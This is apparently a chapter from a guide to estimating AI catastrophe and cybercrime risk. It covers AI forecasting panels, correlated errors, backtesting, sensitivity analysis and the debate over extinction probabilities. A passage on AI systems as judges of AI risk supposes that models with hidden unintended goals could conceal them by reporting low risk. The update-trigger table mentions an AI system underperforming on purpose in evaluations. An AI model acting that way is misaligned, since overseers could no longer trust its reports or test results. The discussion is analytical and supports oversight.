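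The published forecast is the unweighted median of the four. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. The institute's human panel, LEAP, had answered a similar question in May and June:

| AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
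| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The other two must therefore both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three models roughly agreed and one gave a much lower figure. By October, the forecast for 2050 had fallen below 5%, while Harford reports that the forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 8.5%, as in September. A change of this size within weeks could reflect news, a new model in the ensemble or chance variation in the answers, so an analyst should compare several weeks' readings before drawing conclusions from it.

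AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI system will have on the Epoch index in six months. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming that the score is at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This raised the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the forecasts are coherent, a score at the 25th percentile should lower the probability by a similar amount, to about 0.3%, because the average over all possible scores must be 0.47%.

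These conditional forecasts deserve less trust than the main ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts it interviewed thought AI systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. As with conditional trees, the condition also may not be what raises the risk. A high score next March might go with a higher risk partly because both are more likely if companies are racing each other.

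### The same question put to 241 models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used many more models but gave them no web access. The question, taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It set no deadline and included outcomes in which nobody dies, so the answers aren't comparable with AIRO's.

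Kauk put the question to each model five times on 6 November. Repetition matters because a single answer is noisy: only about half the variation between single answers came from lasting differences between the models and their settings. These are the results, next to those of the researchers who had answered the same question:

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
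| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models agreed with each other far more than the researchers did. Newer models agreed more closely still, but their estimates were no higher on average. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model costing $0.03 per million words or word fragments of input put the risk at 7%, and one costing $16 put it at 13.2%. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its best guess but raised the top of its range.

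Kauk thinks the models' agreement on about 10% is more likely to come from repeating an average of what people have written than to show that the figure is right. 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and others may have drawn on the same material without mentioning it.

### Parity with superforecasters

The main argument for taking AI forecasts seriously is their record on questions that now have answers. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, the best of them from a company called Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.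 If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. The test therefore did not detect a difference in accuracy, but it did not rule one out.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to such comparisons earlier in the year. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024 and that AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where fast access to data helps a lot. Developers also keep entering new systems, so one may eventually outscore the superforecasters by luck. If 50 slightly inferior systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed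 would be 92%.

After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. It also noted that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

The point about prices is the most important for risk estimation. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on market questions and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. The scores below are on a scale of 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50:

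| Forecaster, market questions only | Score |
|---|---|
| The institute's test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so the prices didn't give AI an unfair advantage. But without a price, the ordinary models were barely better than always forecasting 50%, and no reliable market price is available for an AI catastrophe in 2050.

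Dominus also tested the objection about difficulty and found that the mix of easy and hard market questions had hardly affected the superforecasters' score. Other contests also suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

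### From short-run accuracy to catastrophe

This record justifies using AI systems for the parts of a risk model that resemble benchmark questions, such as next quarter's ransomware losses or an upcoming AI model's score. It shows they can find relevant data, choose a sensible base rate and avoid careless overconfidence.

AI systems' scores on forecasting questions are much better evidence about their short-range forecasts than about an estimate such as a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2050. The questions resolve quickly, so nobody has tested AI systems on forecasts decades ahead. The scores also barely penalise errors about rare events. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy didn't settle which human forecasters to believe about the long run.

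Good forecasters also have a poor record on AI progress, and so far AI forecasters do too. Astral Codex Ten notes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one that September. Telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI progress is fast doesn't seem to help. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute said the system then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

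AIRO may eventually provide better evidence, because it also forecasts smaller harms over periods as short as six months. Its smallest thresholds are the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and Harford suggests that losses of this size, which we can observe, might be informative about the larger risks. A good record on these forecasts would concern harm from AI rather than football or interest rates, but an analyst would still have to argue that it carries over to forecasts of the death of a tenth of humanity.

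### How much four similar forecasters are worth

Averaging several forecasters helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of those errors is r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. This is the formula for correlated experts from the discussion of hierarchical models, rearranged to give an effective number of people. If r is 0, each forecaster counts in full. If r is 1, they all make the same error and count as one.

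| Correlation of errors | 4 forecasters | 241 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 241 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between the errors of AIRO's four models, they would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding hundreds more models would hardly help. An analyst could measure the correlation on ForecastBench's resolved questions, but not on questions about catastrophes, because nobody knows the models' errors on those.

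Correlated errors also make the spread between forecasters misleading, because it reflects only the part of their errors that they don't share. Kauk's 241 models put the risk of human extinction or disempowerment at 10.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of only 0.3 points and a 95% interval from 9.6% to 10.8%, which is implausibly precise for such a risk. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the spread reflects only a fifth of the error variance, and the standard error is about 9 points, some 30 times as large.

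### Where the shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared errors is training data. Language models from different companies learn from much the same books, papers and websites, so a mistake that is common in those sources can reach all of them. AIRO's four models also come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, because the rule of one model per family allows two families from the same developer. Models from the same developer can still give different answers. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5%, while the company's other model gave at least 4.5%. But a rule of one model per developer would be an easy precaution, and the best commercial forecasting systems already combine models from different firms.

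Adding more AI systems to a panel is no substitute for selecting accurate ones. In Wilson's tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored 12 points per question below the professionals, while the ten best systems almost matched them.

Published human estimates are a second common source. AIRO's models can find the LEAP survey online, so an analyst who averages their forecasts with the survey's may count the experts twice. Suppose an AI forecaster would estimate 10% from the evidence alone, but moves halfway to the experts' 2% and reports 6%. Averaging 6% and 2% gives 4%, which puts three-quarters of the weight on the experts' view when the analyst meant to give it half.

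Human forecasters read the same surveys as AI systems and also copy each other, but AI systems are easier to test for copying. An analyst can run the same panel twice, once with access to published forecasts and once without, as ForecastBench does with the market price. If the estimate moves a lot, much of it was borrowed. This test doesn't remove what a model learned in training. To do that, as Kauk suggests, researchers would need to train a model on data without the published estimates.

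### AI systems as judges of AI risk

Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular. The companies that train the models have an interest in the answer, and their training affects how the models describe risk. A company could lower a model's risk estimates unintentionally, just by training it to sound balanced and reassuring.

There is little evidence so far that AI systems understate the risk compared with people. AIRO's forecasts are higher than the LEAP experts' for every date on which both have published one, though this is only mildly reassuring because LEAP's figures may be too low. In Kauk's study, the more expensive models gave higher estimates than the cheaper ones. Human experts also have conflicts of interest, especially those who work for AI companies.

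Another reply is that an AI forecaster leaves a full record, which outsiders can inspect and rerun. The record is useful but can be incomplete. In the ransomware study, the Opus panel's written reasons left out the $165,000 starting point. It appeared only in the models' longer reasoning before answering, so someone who read only the written reasons would have missed the mistake.

Using AI systems to forecast AI risk is most circular when the risk is that they acquire goals their developers did not intend and conceal them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that current systems are dangerous in this way, and that safe systems would report a low risk 90% of the time. If dangerous systems would do so only 20% of the time, a low report reduces the probability of danger from 10% to 2.4%. But if dangerous systems conceal the problem and report a low risk 80% of the time, the probability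 falls only to 9%. Using models from several developers makes coordinated concealment less likely, but an AI system's own forecast is still weak evidence of safety from this risk. The analyst should rely more on human experts and on tests of what the systems do when they have an opportunity to cause harm.

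## Judging whether an estimate can bear a decision

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check estimates of that risk against outcomes, whether the estimates come from people or AI systems. Jackson and colleagues see this as a dilemma, because analysts can't show that a risk model is right without the outcomes it exists to help people avoid. Analysts can still test parts of the model, and many decisions don't need an accurate estimate of the total risk.

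### Testing the parts that have outcomes

Backtesting means giving a risk model only the information available at a past date and comparing its results with what happened next. For example, an analyst could use data up to 2022 to set the inputs of a ransomware model, then calculate the losses for 2023. If reported losses were three times the model's estimate, the analyst would look for the faulty input. But the reports could also be wrong, because sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause.

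Backtesting mostly checks the estimate of risk without AI, which is rarely the most uncertain part. Even this check is getting harder, because attackers now use AI in ways that nobody records, so recent data no longer show what crime would look like without AI.

Uplift trials can test the estimated effect of AI. Suppose a risk model implies that AI should raise beginners' success at a hacking task from 20% to 40%, but a large trial finds a rise to only 22%. The estimate for that step is then probably too high, at least for beginners. The analyst has to write down the prediction before using the trial's data in the risk model, because a model fitted to the trial will agree with it anyway. Murray and colleagues hope to register such predictions for cyber trials, which they expect to be the least noisy test available.

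A risk model may also predict changes in crime large enough to see. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI systems can solve every task in BountyBench, ransomware groups will on average carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which they steal data as well as encrypting it. Murray and colleagues think companies that track attacks would notice the rise. They add that if a model predicted ten times the damage but yearly losses showed no effect, that would be significant evidence against the model.

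Suppose an analyst is 60% confident in a risk model that predicts attacks will double next year. The analyst puts the probability of a doubling at 80% if the model is right and 10% if it is wrong. Confidence should then rise to 92% if attacks double and fall to 25% if they don't. But if attacks had a 70% chance of doubling even if the model were wrong, a doubling would raise confidence only to 63%. This is a difficulty for cybercrime, where AI systems, defences and criminals' habits all change at the same time, so attacks could double even if the model is wrong.

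### Repeating the estimate and testing the reviewers

A second team can repeat the whole estimate without seeing the first team's inputs. If the two results differ by a factor of ten, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of three or more. SaferAI partly did this when it asked human and simulated experts the same ransomware questions. The two groups' estimates of the increase in risk from AI differed more than tenfold in some cases, and that gap is a better guide to the uncertainty than either group's own interval.

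Agreement between repeated estimates is less informative, because they can all be wrong. SaferAI's simulated experts gave estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other whether they used an AI system's Cybench or BountyBench result. A single AI model produced both sets of estimates, so their agreement shows that the model was consistent but is little evidence that the estimates are accurate.

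Analysts can also test whoever reviews the inputs. In the SaferAI test described earlier, the team planted three false values among twelve probabilities, and the reviewer rejected all three. The errors were large. The team had raised one best guess from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and had cut a third from 90% to 25%. The reviewer's only objection to the smallest change was that the figures felt "a little high".

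The reviewer rejected all three falsified values, but three cases are too few to show much about how often a review catches mistakes. A reviewer who notices only 37% of false values would catch all three one time in twenty. The published log covers only the falsified steps, so readers can't tell how the reviewer reacted to the nine genuine values. Someone who objects to half of all values, true or false, would reject all three planted ones one time in eight. Even a perfect result would show only that the reviewer agreed with the team, and both could be wrong about crime. A more convincing test would use several reviewers and smaller errors, and would count objections to genuine values.

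### Sensitivity analysis and Shapley values

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs could change a decision. The analyst varies one input at a time across its plausible range and recalculates the result. The table shows the results, using invented ranges, for the earlier example, in which criminals with AI cause expected damage of about $63 million a year.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Expected damage |
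|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 240 | 100 to 1,000 | $26 million to $264 million |
| Attempts per group | 12 | 8 to 20 | $42 million to $106 million |
| Success rate | 4% | 3% to 6% | $48 million to $95 million |
| Damage per success | $550,000 | $400,000 to $800,000 | $46 million to $92 million |

If a company would act only when damage exceeds $150 million, the number of groups is the only input that could change its decision by itself, so research on that number is worth the most. But varying one input at a time misses the effect of changing several together. With 20 attempts per group and a 6% success rate, the damage would reach $158 million without any extra groups.

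Shapley values instead measure how much each input contributed to a change in the total. An input's contribution can depend on the order in which the inputs change. Suppose AI doubles the yearly number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 and triples the success rate from 2% to 6%, so successful attacks rise from 20 to 120. If the number of attempts changes first, it adds 20 successful attacks and the success rate then adds 80. If the success rate changes first, it adds 40 and the number of attempts then adds 60. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains for bank forecasts. Here the values are 40 for attempts and 60 for the success rate, which add up to the total increase of 100.

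Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the damage. Because their risk equation multiplies its quantities, each quantity contributes the log of the factor by which it grew, regardless of the order in which the quantities are changed. In the example, the number of attempts doubles (ln 2 = 0.69) and the success rate triples (ln 3 = 1.10), so the number of attempts accounts for 39% of the increase in log damage and the success rate for 61%.

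Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. Lorenz and Fritz's repetition of the ransomware study allows a small check. For the most capable AI system considered, the human panel's and the two AI panels' estimates of the yearly number of attacks differed by up to 19-fold. Yet growth in the number of groups, rather than in attempts per group, accounted for 61% of the increase with the human figures, 69% with GPT-5.1's and 66% with Opus 4.1's. The ranking was the same for all three panels, although they could all still be making the same mistake.

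### The case against extinction probabilities

These checks need a risk model with separate parts, and many published probabilities of human extinction don't come from such a model. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such numbers.

On one view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with a record of similar events, with a theory of how the event would happen, or with a personal history of accurate forecasts. Astronomers have the first two for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither, because the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution are too unlike the loss of control over AI to provide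 a base rate, and no theory yields a probability instead.

A good track record doesn't help much either, because scoring rules barely penalise forecasters for exaggerating small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably with the logarithmic score that the other forecaster is better, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

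Those figures overstate the difficulty, because a tester could ask only about rare events. If forecasters gave each of about 300 such events a 1% chance and none happened, that would be enough to reject the 1% figure. As with seed questions, though, skill at forecasting these events might not carry over to forecasting human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts the release of open AI models burdens people who could reasonably reject a guess as justification, so it owes them a better explanation. Taken at face value, even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could justify halting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make them. But forecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress,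 which gives some reason to suspect that the estimates are too low.

They republished the essay in 2026 and wrote that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They also stressed that they support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP survey. In the original essay, they had already favoured forecasts of measurable things, such as AI's performance on realistic tasks or its effects on the economy. They had also recommended policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

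### Two replies

Defenders of extinction forecasts reply that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the yearly risk were below 0.01%. This holds if the government is only weighing cost against expected loss, but it gives only an upper limit on the implied probability. The government may also have had other reasons, such as doubting that the safeguard would work. And the argument doesn't make any particular expert's estimate of 5% more reliable.

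The reply does count against some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities. A reader commented under the essay that someone who thinks these risks can't be estimated shouldn't be confident about that claim either. They also put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a view about government, and someone who gives more weight to safety can reject it without disagreeing with them about forecasting.

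Another reply is that outsiders can audit explicit numbers but not words such as "negligible". This is true of a risk model, since a critic of SaferAI's ransomware estimate can change the number of attacker groups and see how much the total moves. But a bare probability of extinction has no underlying model to inspect. Numbers don't guarantee clear communication either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by presenting a 15% chance of doom as a sign of techno-optimism.

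Harford adds that even an accurate number may not help. Planners at a mainframe computer company once forecast the world's demand for computing power without seriously considering that laptops and game consoles might supply it. Similarly, a government that knows the chance of catastrophe is 5% still doesn't know whether to regulate DNA sales or autonomous AI agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong when someone offers a panel's extinction probability as the main reason for a burdensome restriction. It is much weaker against estimates of ransomware damage, or of how far a safeguard would reduce that damage, because analysts can compare these estimates with records and trials.

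### Belief, plausibility and bands

When the evidence doesn't justify a single probability, the analyst can report something less exact. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests splitting a judgement into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to one. "Belief" is the certainty that it will happen, and "plausibility" is one minus the certainty that it won't. For the partly seen die described earlier, belief in a star is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6.

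Two experts can give the same probability based on very different evidence. One who says 25% might be 25% certain of a catastrophe and 75% certain that there won't be one. Another might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% certainty of a catastrophe, 0.3% certainty that there won't be one and 99.6% ignorance. The evidence favours safety by three to one in both cases, so both experts say 25%. But the plausibility of a catastrophe, which is 100% minus the certainty that there won't be one, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. Lohn therefore advises policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

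Those questions are worth asking because the answers show whether an expert's number comes from evidence or from the lack of it. The triplets are less convincing. An expert who can't justify a probability of 25% probably can't justify 99.6% ignorance either, and a plausibility close to 100% rules out almost nothing. Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, especially when the analyst has combined conflicting opinions.

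*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands for likelihood and severity, such as one band per order of magnitude. An assessor then only has to decide whether a probability lies between, say, 0.1% and 1%, and record the evidence and assumptions behind that choice. The paper compares this to probability bounds analysis, which carries a lower and an upper limit through a calculation.

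Murray and colleagues summarise the method as multiplying the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If these lie between 10% and 100%, 1% and 10%, and 1% and 10% respectively, the product lies between 0.001% and 1%. The result spans a factor of a thousand, although each input spans only a factor of ten.

Bands can also hide or exaggerate differences. With limits at 1% and 10%, a risk of 1.1% falls in the same band as a risk of 9% but in a different band from a risk of 0.9%. If a decision changes at 2%, the analyst should ask directly whether the risk is above or below 2%.

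### When an interval settles the choice

An interval is narrow enough if every value in it leads to the same decision. Suppose an attack that would cost $10 billion has a yearly probability between 0.5% and 5%, and a safeguard would halve it. The safeguard prevents expected losses of between $25 million and $250 million a year. If it costs $10 million a year, it is worth buying at every probability in that range, so nobody has to settle the disagreement about the risk first.

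If the safeguard costs $100 million, it breaks even at a risk of 2%, because half of 2% of $10 billion is $100 million. The interval spans 2%, so it doesn't settle the choice. Buying would waste $75 million a year if the risk is 0.5%, and declining would cost an expected $150 million a year if it is 5%. A decision-maker who wants to avoid the larger mistake would buy. Someone who weighs the two ends against each other should buy only if the upper end gets at least a third of the weight. Research that showed which side of 2% the risk lies on would also be worth paying for.

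The safeguard's effect needs an interval too. If the $10 million safeguard might prevent only a tenth of the attacks instead of half, its benefit could be as low as $5 million a year, and the first choice would no longer be settled.

### Comparing a partial estimate with a threshold

A regulator may want to know whether the total risk is below a threshold, but most risk models cover only some scenarios. Murray and colleagues propose working out how the modelled scenarios relate to the wider category of risk and scaling the threshold to match. The analyst then calculates how effective the safeguards must be to keep the modelled risk below the scaled threshold, and measures whether they are that effective.

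Suppose the threshold for AI-assisted cybercrime is $1 billion a year in expected damage, and nine modelled scenarios add up to $300 million. If those scenarios make up between 20% and 50% of all such damage, their share of the threshold is between $200 million and $500 million, so the estimate could be above or below it. A regulator certifying safety should use the stricter figure of $200 million, which the estimate exceeds. Even $200 million could be too high, because past data will overstate the nine scenarios' share if AI makes new kinds of attack possible.

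A partial estimate is better at showing that the total has crossed a threshold than at showing that it hasn't. If the nine scenarios added up to $1.2 billion, adding the missing ones couldn't lower the total. The regulator would still have to check that the nine estimates weren't too high, for example because they assumed that defenders would not respond.

Certifying safety is hard even with good data. American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A type of aircraft would have to fly three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight, to demonstrate this with 95% confidence from experience alone.

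Ranking safeguards requires less accuracy than comparing total damage with a threshold, because errors that affect all the safeguards equally don't change their order. In the earlier comparison of staff training with spam filters, training ranked first whether annual damage was $40 million or $400 million. A tenfold error could easily put the total on the wrong side of a threshold. The ranking can still be wrong if an error affects some safeguards more than others. For example, SaferAI's benchmarks leave out social engineering, so its models could misjudge the value of staff training compared with faster software updates.

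### What to disclose and when to update

Readers can judge whether an estimate suits their decision only if the published report includes more than the result. It should give:

- the event, the period, and the assumptions about laws, defences and access to AI;
- the structure of the risk model and the scenarios it leaves out;
- the range and evidence for each important input;
- the pooling rule, priors and weights, with results for reasonable alternatives;
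- whether to read the total as a lower limit, a central estimate or an upper limit;
- who made, reviewed and paid for the estimate;
- the near-term observations that would count against it.

Some details of a risk estimate could help attackers, for instance by revealing which step of an attack benefits most from AI. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured publishing the general findings and giving detailed scenarios and values only to trusted technical bodies. The public can't audit the withheld values, so an independent reviewer needs full access. The participants also thought that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it sells services to. Some suggested legal protection for people who disclose a risk before a remedy exists.

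The workshop did not agree on how often to update a risk model. Participants generally wanted changes in the evidence to trigger updates, instead of relying on fixed dates alone. This is easier if the analyst keeps a list of assumptions, with the evidence for each and the degree of confidence in it. For a ransomware model, the triggers might look like this:

| Event | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|
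| A developer releases a much more capable AI system | AI's effect on every quantity |
| AI systems solve every task in the benchmark | The link between test scores and risk, using a harder benchmark |
| Investigators document a new kind of attack | The list of scenarios and the share of the risk they cover |
| Companies widely adopt a new defence | The success rates of the steps it blocks |
| Evaluators find that an AI system underperformed on purpose | Everything based on that system's test results |

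It is still sensible to set a latest date for review, because many small changes can add up without any of them triggering an update. The analyst should keep the old version and report how much each input contributed to the change. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* uses Shapley values to calculate these contributions. Defenders may need new safeguards if an estimate doubles because AI systems have improved, but if it doubles because the analyst has corrected an old mistake, someone should also review the decisions that relied on the old figure.
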